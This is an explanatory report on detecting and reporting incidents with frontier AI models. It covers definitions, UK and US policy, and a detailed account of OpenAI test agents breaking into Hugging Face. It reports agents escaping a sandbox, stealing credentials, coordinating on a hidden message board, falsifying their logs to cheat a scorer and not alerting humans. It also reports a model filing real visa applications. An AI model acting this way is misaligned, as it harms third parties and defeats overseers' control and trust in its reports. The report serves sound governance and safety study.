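# Incidents with very capable AI models: how they are detected and reported

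## What can go wrong with a very capable model, and why governments may not hear of it

Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, so that somebody can look for the cause and warn others. Airlines and hospitals have done it for decades. For the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models the practice is new, and people still disagree about what counts as an incident, who has to report it and what the authority should do next. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body, while information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers,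 researchers, governments and civil society.

### Models and agents

A general-purpose model, which many policy papers call a foundation model, is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies use to build other products. The same model may draft a letter, repair a computer program and explain a tax form. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by processing enormous amounts of text and other data on specialised chips. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

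A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Because that standard rises every few months, laws usually rely on a fixed measure, the computing power used in training. The United States chose a different test in 2026 for a voluntary framework. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA) will run new models against a secret benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and use the results to decide which are frontier models. A developer may ask in advance whether a model it is working on is likely to qualify, but outsiders cannot work this out because they do not know the benchmark.

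A model alone turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. Software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This loop can run for hours with nobody watching, and one system may have several agents that divide the work. A wrong answer does harm only when a person acts on it, but an agent can itself delete a file or send an email.

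A US executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents. A federal text about "SI agents" therefore concerns systems that exist today, whereas researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns of the confusion.

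### The stages at which trouble can arise

Things can go wrong long before the public has heard of a model. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights. In the later phases, the model often practises long tasks as an agent with working tools, and software rewards success. The model is therefore already acting before anyone knows well what it can do.

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. It takes place in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a set of computers and network limits that the model is meant to stay within. To find the full extent of a model's abilities, testers may switch off safeguards that the public version will have, so the model in the sandbox can be more dangerous than the one released later. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA as saying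 that new federal guidance is aimed particularly at agents that their developers have not yet released and that run with reduced safeguards.

The next stage is internal use by the developer's staff, often on the company's own code and computers, and often before any customer can use the model. The developer then releases the model to selected customers or to everyone. The stages overlap, because evaluation begins during training and continues after release, and staff may be using one version while the next is still in training.

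### Four kinds of event

The examples below are invented.

The first kind is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that breach the limits set on its task or on human oversight. This definition follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, published in October 2026, to which CISA was referring. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow billing database and tells it to work only on a copy. The copy lacks one table, so the agent finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, logs in to the live database and fetches the table from there. The agent finishes the job and no customer notices anything, but it has broken the instruction to work only on the copy. If an engineer had noticed that the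 agent could get the password and had removed it in time, the event would have been a near miss, which creates a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one.

The agencies' list of control incidents includes making payments, sending messages to outsiders and moving physical machinery without authorisation. A control incident does not have to involve breaking into computers.

A capability finding is the discovery, usually in testing, that a model can do something dangerous that its developer had not expected or had not ruled out. Suppose that two weeks before a release, an outside testing firm gives the new model a copy of the software that runs a water company's pumps. The model finds a flaw that would let an intruder stop the pumps, and writes working code to exploit it. The previous model had found nothing of interest in the same software. The new model did all this inside the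 sandbox and at the testers' request, so nobody has lost control of anything. But the developer now knows what the model can do, and that affects whether it should release the model as planned.

In a misuse incident, a person uses a model to cause harm, and the model does what that person asked. For example, a fraudster uses a publicly available model to write four thousand letters in the style of a pension fund, each tailored to its recipient, and some recipients send money.

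A model is stolen or leaked when its weights leave the developer's control. For example, a contractor might copy the weights to a private drive and sell them. The buyer can then run the model without a monitor (a person, program or second model that looks for signs of trouble) and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no way to recall the copy.

The AI's role differs by type of incident. In a theft, the model is the target. In misuse, it is a tool; Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to strengthen deceptive messages. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* stresses this because ordinary cybersecurity rules focus on what happened to the attacked system. The AI plays none of these roles in a capability finding,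 which may involve no attack and no departure from instructions.

A single event can involve more than one kind of incident. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server has caused both a control incident and a leak. A capability may be discovered only because an agent has just used it against a real target. If a stranger hides instructions in a web page and an agent reads and obeys them, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so the primary cause is the attack rather than a control incident. Other bodies define the boundaries between these categories differently.

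### What an outsider can see

Misuse usually leaves somebody with a reason to complain. A pensioner who loses money to a scam goes to the bank or the police, and a newspaper may report it. A stolen model may turn up for sale, and the intrusion can leave traces that security teams already know how to look for.

Control incidents and capability findings often involve no such person. Many occur before release, when the model has no customers. They may harm nobody; under the agencies' definition, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party". The evidence is a log of the agent's commands and written reasoning, or a table of test results, stored on the developer's computers. In the billing example, a regulator could inspect the live database and find nothing missing.

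A co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. For the rest, the public depends almost wholly on what the developers disclosed. The writer's own tally is more than 80, which suggests how much the total depends on who counts and how. He also has a security business to promote, and no count of disclosures can show how many incidents went undisclosed.

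An incident can go unnoticed even when it affects someone outside the developer. The same article says that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that this went undetected for 72 days. It also says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach of an Australian government system. The Philadelphia case is harder to address with a reporting law, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not detected.

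Commercial secrecy also makes it harder for governments to learn of problems. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out that developers used to publish the computing power and design behind their large models, but that OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, citing competition and safety. They also expected that more testing before release, though good practice, could mean a new capability exists for longer before the world hears of it.

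Knowledge of an incident therefore lies scattered among several parties, who recur in every case.

- The developer trains the model and holds the weights, the logs and most of the test results. It is usually the only party that can reconstruct what an agent did and why.
- An outside evaluator tests the model for the developer or for a government. It sees its own tests and little else, and it can be part of the cause: TechRadar attributes some of Anthropic's incidents to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, which left test machines on the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.
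- An affected third party is a person or organisation whose systems or affairs the agent touched. It may see a strange login without any sign that an AI model was behind it.
- A regulator can demand information and punish a failure to give it, within the limits of its statute.
- A public safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the centre within NIST that helped to write the October guidance, tests models and advises government. It has technical staff whom most regulators lack, but it generally depends on developers' cooperation.

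### The British warning of 2024

The fear that governments would hear of such events late, or from the press, predates the incidents of 2026. This risk was easy to see in the United Kingdom because of how it regulates AI. Its white paper of March 2023 left AI to the existing regulators, each in its own field. The government's response to the consultation that followed, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, defended this sector-based approach as agile and pointed to the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) for the study of advanced models. A medicines or banking regulator will hear about AI that fails in a hospital or a bank, but a model still in training belongs to no sector, so an incident involving it may not reach any of these regulators.

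Soon after the white paper, Mulani and Whittlestone wrote that the government had a "foresight gap", meaning that it could not see new capabilities coming. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers of the largest models would send the government reports before training, at intervals during it, and before and after release. The reports would give the results of the developers' evaluations, including tests for unintended dangerous capabilities. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that government access to the finished model would not be enough, because it comes after training and because officials might lack the skill to repeat some of the tests. They also warned that a developer that must share bad results may prefer not to run the test. Their scheme would have caught capability findings better than control incidents, because developers would have reported on a schedule rather than in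 response to events.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, published Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* shortly before the general election of July 2024. Shane noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. He argued that an official reporting system would show the government how AI was going wrong in real use so that it could correct its rules, coordinate the response to major incidents and the investigation of their causes, and give early warning of larger harms.

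Shaffer Shane argued that without an incident reporting system, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, might not hear about four groups of incident. The first was incidents in highly capable foundation models, such as "misaligned agents", which pursue something other than what their operators intended. The others were failures in the government's own use of AI, misuse such as disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. He found that some regulators would collect some reports, but that these were unlikely to capture the new kinds of harm that frontier AI could bring. He wrote that the government should learn of such harms "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting".

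He recommended three immediate steps:

1. The government should set up a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services, perhaps by extending the standard under which public bodies already publish details of their algorithms.
2. It should commission regulators and consult experts to find out where the most worrying gaps lie.
3. The department should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

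The steps are modest compared with the problem they were meant to address. None of them would have obliged a developer to report anything, and the one that Shaffer Shane called low-hanging fruit concerns benefits offices and schools rather than developers' test environments. His figure of 10,000 counts failures of deployed systems that journalists had already found. It supports the general case for reporting but doesn't cover incidents before release, where the argument rests on reasoning about who would be in a position to know. Veera Siivonen of the AI governance firm Saidot, interviewed at the time for ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, agreed with the recommendations but thought them only a first step.

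In September 2025 the Centre published a second report, on the country's readiness for AI emergencies. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* notes the Centre's view that the risk of major incidents was growing as AI became more powerful and widespread. The events of 2026 have since tested the 2024 warning, especially the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

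## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and who knew when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to go there. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible.

Most of the detail comes from two documents of 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reconstructed what the agents did from messages and transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to the period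 around the attack, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. In each exercise, the agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way and stated that an agent that did so would fail.

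Many of the exercises have no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI counted 198 exercises that no model had solved. These made up 22% of the set, but 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another.

For this test OpenAI switched off its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous hacking work in its public products. The agents also ran without the standing instructions about staying within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial coding agents, and without the second model that can review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the models also had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to turn down a hacking task. After the incident, OpenAI found in its own preliminary experiments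 that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

With those safeguards off, safety depended on containment. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software packages through an internal server that fetched them from outside. The server ran Artifactory, a product from the company JFrog. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, each in its own sandbox, but they shared the package server.

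About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use, though with the classifiers on.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

Problems with the package server began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials to create files on the site, although OpenAI found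 no link between this and the July attack.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The run continued until the agents' traffic took the server down late on 4 July.

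Responders found the administrator-level compromise only then. They rebuilt the server, closed the routes they knew about and informed JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. Under the definition US agencies adopted in October, the takeover of the package server was by itself a control incident.

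### The attack

The times below are in UTC. Most come from OpenAI's report, but Wijk and colleagues are the source for when the first runs started and when many agents stopped on 12 July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents of the restarted evaluation begin to run. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches a public website. |
| 8 July, evening | Agents begin to gather on a new message board on the rebuilt package server. |
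| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in a workspace that a customer rents from Modal, a cloud computing company. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent extracts confidential data from a live Hugging Face server. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment. |
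| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to strange activity on its own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports. |

Published accounts give different start dates because they start from different events. In one passage Wijk and colleagues date the launch of the experiments to 8 July, but the earliest transcripts in their data start on the evening of 7 July, which fits OpenAI's date for the restart. OpenAI begins its account of the intrusion on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and the actions it recovered run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, as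 skybrian quoted it in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face drew on the agents' logs from a code sandbox, so its record evidently includes work they did before they reached its own systems. The break-in itself started on 11 July, which explains why the company also wrote of "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure.

The best-known number, the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, includes the agents' preparation. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it from Hugging Face's timeline. In the daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 4,900 of the actions fall on 9 and 10 July, when the agents were still preparing. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677.

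Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had written about "the agent" in the singular. Hundreds of agents that shared credentials and tools could look like one intruder from inside its network.

Most of the agents joined the attack within hours. On the morning of 11 July, one agent showed that it could extract data from a Hugging Face server. A second did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds dropped other projects to take part. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% joined. A few agents assigned work to the rest. OpenAI calculated that the group took under 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system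 to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They collected passwords and keys for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging system. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, whose exercises overlap with ExploitGym's. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never became part of the product.

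Modal's customer was the other main victim. The agents took over the customer's workspace, which was running CyberGym, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said the agents did not compromise its platform. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. In its August report OpenAI described an account on one unnamed service where the agents had kept stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no effect on that service beyond the account.

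The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, some of them gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. One group of agents that day ran on another unreleased model and reused material that earlier agents left behind. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

### How OpenAI learned that it was the source

Hugging Face detected the break-in through a combination of warning signs picked out by its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise in security records, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, and said so publicly, but did not know whose it was. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described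 the attack without naming a culprit.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity around the package server. Responders connected the activity to ExploitGym and began to stop the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. The responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two during its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

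On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This accurately describes the alert, but the alert was about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI later said was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alarm about Hugging Face while the agents were inside it. The company made the connection to Hugging Face nine days after the agents got in, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out and four days after the break-in became public.

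Hugging Face saw the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Each company had evidence that the other lacked, and they identified the source when they compared it. Hugging Face was better prepared than most victims would be. If it had noticed nothing, OpenAI would probably still have found the stolen credentials on 20 July and warned it, but the agents would have had up to another week inside its systems. OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors the agents' written reasoning. It says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but no outsider has confirmed the claim.

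OpenAI's report on the incident does not mention regulators. The EU AI Office received a report. California later ruled that the incident was not reportable under its law.

### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers. The passage Schneier quotes calls the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July and largely kept to it in August. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution.

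Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded instead that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how their solutions would be scored. Within hours of opening the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right one for any exercise. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine, such as replacing the target with an easier one or altering the record of their own actions.

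OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around it, when they could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Under either motive, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the record suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

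The agents understood the limits of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". A few held back. One judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none did.

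OpenAI traces the behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing beyond the task increased during a training run that helped produce the research model. Harder exercises and longer working time also made agents more likely to join the message board. Wijk and colleagues could not test this explanation because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave the training out of their investigation. The investigation also did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

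Nobody has explained publicly why so many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, so they cannot say whether the agents would otherwise have reached their goal. There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

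The transcripts are not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they might have missed more skilful falsification. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither document explains the difference. Anyone investigating a similar incident would need to know which logs an agent can alter.

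## Deciding what counts as an incident

Before anyone can report an incident, somebody has to decide that one has happened. The reporting trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable. If the trigger comes late, the authority learns of an incident only after it has caused damage, while a very early trigger can produce more reports of trivial events than the authority can handle.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether an event must have caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", while most definitions written for policy require harm. Sidhu and colleagues think this difference matters more than the many rival schemes for classifying incidents. A database can classify the same case by both its cause and its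 effects, but governments eventually have to reconcile their definitions because these determine who has a legal obligation.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in the design of a reporting system. One is the "level of risk materialization", or how far a danger must have advanced towards harm before anyone has to report it. A law could require a report only after harm occurs. It could also require one when an agent crosses a boundary or nearly does, when a test uncovers a dangerous ability, or when an event undermines the developer's argument that its model is safe.

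### Harm done

The best-known definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

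- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the law that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A "serious" AI incident involves a more severe form of the same harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An event that has caused none of these harms but "could plausibly lead to" one is an AI hazard.

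Harm is a practical trigger because people outside the company can often see it, and courts and regulators are used to proving it. The OECD surveyed more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws before choosing it. The definition applies whatever the cause, so a victim doesn't need to know whether an attacker, a fault or the model's own conduct caused the damage. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and an organisation's financial or reputational loss as harm to property. They accept that a system can do harm before its release, although their example is a developer that infringes copyright during training.

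A definition of "incident" that requires harm excludes events in which an agent does something alarming but harms nobody. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. These filings don't clearly fit any of the OECD's four categories of harm.

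### A boundary crossed without instruction

Under the guidance that three US agencies published in October, an event can be a control incident without causing harm. It counts if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight. According to National Law Review, those limits may be "explicit or implicit", so Anthropic's model could breach them by applying for real visas even if Anthropic had no written rule against it. Hoefer concludes that the visa applications look a lot like a control incident.

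The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas US law defines a cybersecurity incident by its target, the system or information attacked. Federal exercises had mainly treated AI as a target. One that CISA held with industry, according to SecurityWeek, dealt with incidents that "actually or imminently jeopardize" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems and information connected with it. In May 2026 Nelson still listed "victim or target" as the role of AI that fitted the working definition NIST shared with CISA. Neither wording would easily cover the visa applications, since nobody had compromised the model or the State Department.

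The two kinds of incident can overlap. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. NIST may divide its main incident-response guidance the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

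#### Why prompt injection falls outside

The guidance counts an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, The Vanguard USA reports. The definition therefore excludes prompt injection, in which an agent obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, and backdoored models, which somebody has altered to misbehave on a hidden signal.

National Law Review distinguishes control incidents from prompt injections by whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The two need different responses. After a prompt injection, investigators look for an attacker, and the developer tries to stop the agent obeying text from strangers. A control incident has no attacker, and the fault lies in the training, the task or the containment. If a government counted them together, it could not tell which problem was growing.

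The co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, objects to the exclusion and calls it a blind spot. For the victim, an agent found in its systems is an intrusion, whoever gave the order. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a similar argument by an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security and sponsored the original article. He thinks the distinction is hard to apply because the agent's intent is often unknown at the time. Investigators have an account, its permissions and a record of what it did.

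Both writers have products to sell, but the events of July support their claims. Hugging Face at first knew only that its intruder was an autonomous AI system, so it could not have told whether this was a control incident or an attack by a criminal using an agent. OpenAI's records were needed to settle the question.

The exclusion therefore suits a final classification by someone who has the agent's logs, but it is a poor way to decide whether to send a first report, because a developer that suspected prompt injection could stay silent while it investigated. The US government may still learn of the excluded events another way. Hoefer writes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, is also looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user gets around a model's safeguards).

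It can also be unclear what the operator instructed. An agent that attacks a real server when its instructions describe an offline simulation, as in some of Anthropic's incidents, has arguably done what it was told. The word "implicit" supports the opposite reading, since Anthropic plainly did not want its models to attack strangers. Two careful companies could still classify the same log differently.

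### A near miss

The US agencies also invite reports of near misses, events that create a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer gives the usual reason for collecting such reports, which is that they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than what failed in a single accident.

Other dangerous industries already report failures that cause no harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) cites a US nuclear operator that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours. The facility limits the release of radiation if a reactor core melts, and there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories must also report spills, even those that came nowhere near making anyone ill. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for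 AI.

The term "near miss" is ambiguous because people disagree about what was narrowly missed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figures don't show how often products on sale fail.

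Eurasia Review calls this a near miss because the investigators found no resulting harm, and Perset and Aranda would agree, since they classify near misses as hazards. Under the US definition, the same event looks like a completed control incident, because the agent had already gone beyond its task when it approached the maintainer, and the refusal prevented only the harm. A US near miss happens before the agent has crossed any limit. Adding up British and American "near misses" without checking which sense each report uses gives a meaningless total.

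The other difficulty is the number of possible reports. Lebanon24 cites BeyondTrust research in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks to handle roughly 132,000 user requests. Agents doing ordinary work will sometimes try to use files or tools they lack permission for. If every denied attempt counted as a near miss, there would be too many reports for any authority to read. Completed incidents seem to be far rarer. The same article mentions a laboratory that disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations.

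### A capability finding

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities in which "Critical" is the level above "High". On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

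It is doubtful whether this was an incident. No agent left its task, nobody outside the company was affected, and testing is supposed to produce such findings. The US definition excludes them because the tester instructed the model to attack a practice target. The OECD's idea of a hazard fits better, since it covers a "circumstance" as well as an event and includes AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. But Perset and Aranda did not write it with test results in mind, and a hazard that exists in every powerful model is not a very useful trigger for reporting.

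A capability finding is still worth reporting to a government because it may be the earliest warning anyone gets. It bears on whether to release the model, how closely to guard the weights and how strong the next test environment must be. It may also give the owners of vulnerable software time to prepare.

Timing is the main obstacle to treating a capability finding as an incident. An intrusion starts at a specific time, but developers learn about a capability gradually, over weeks of tests. For Astra, the reporting deadline could have been counted from 7 August, from 1 September, 25 days later, or from some earlier day when a result first worried a researcher. A statement that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability also partly reflects the limits of the tests. The word "incident" suggests fault too, and recording each bad result as an incident would increase the danger Mulani and Whittlestone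 saw, that developers would avoid tests with awkward results.

A better rule would require a separate notice when the developer first concludes that it can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. That conclusion has a date and usually a written record. The developer would still choose its own thresholds unless the law set them. The notice also wouldn't show whether the model will use its abilities unasked, which the other triggers are meant to cover.

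### An event that weakens the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ortega's proposal would require developers of frontier models to write a version called a national security case before each public release. He wrote the proposal at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. The main claim of a national security case might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. The evidence could be an experiment comparing how well novices do with and without the model.

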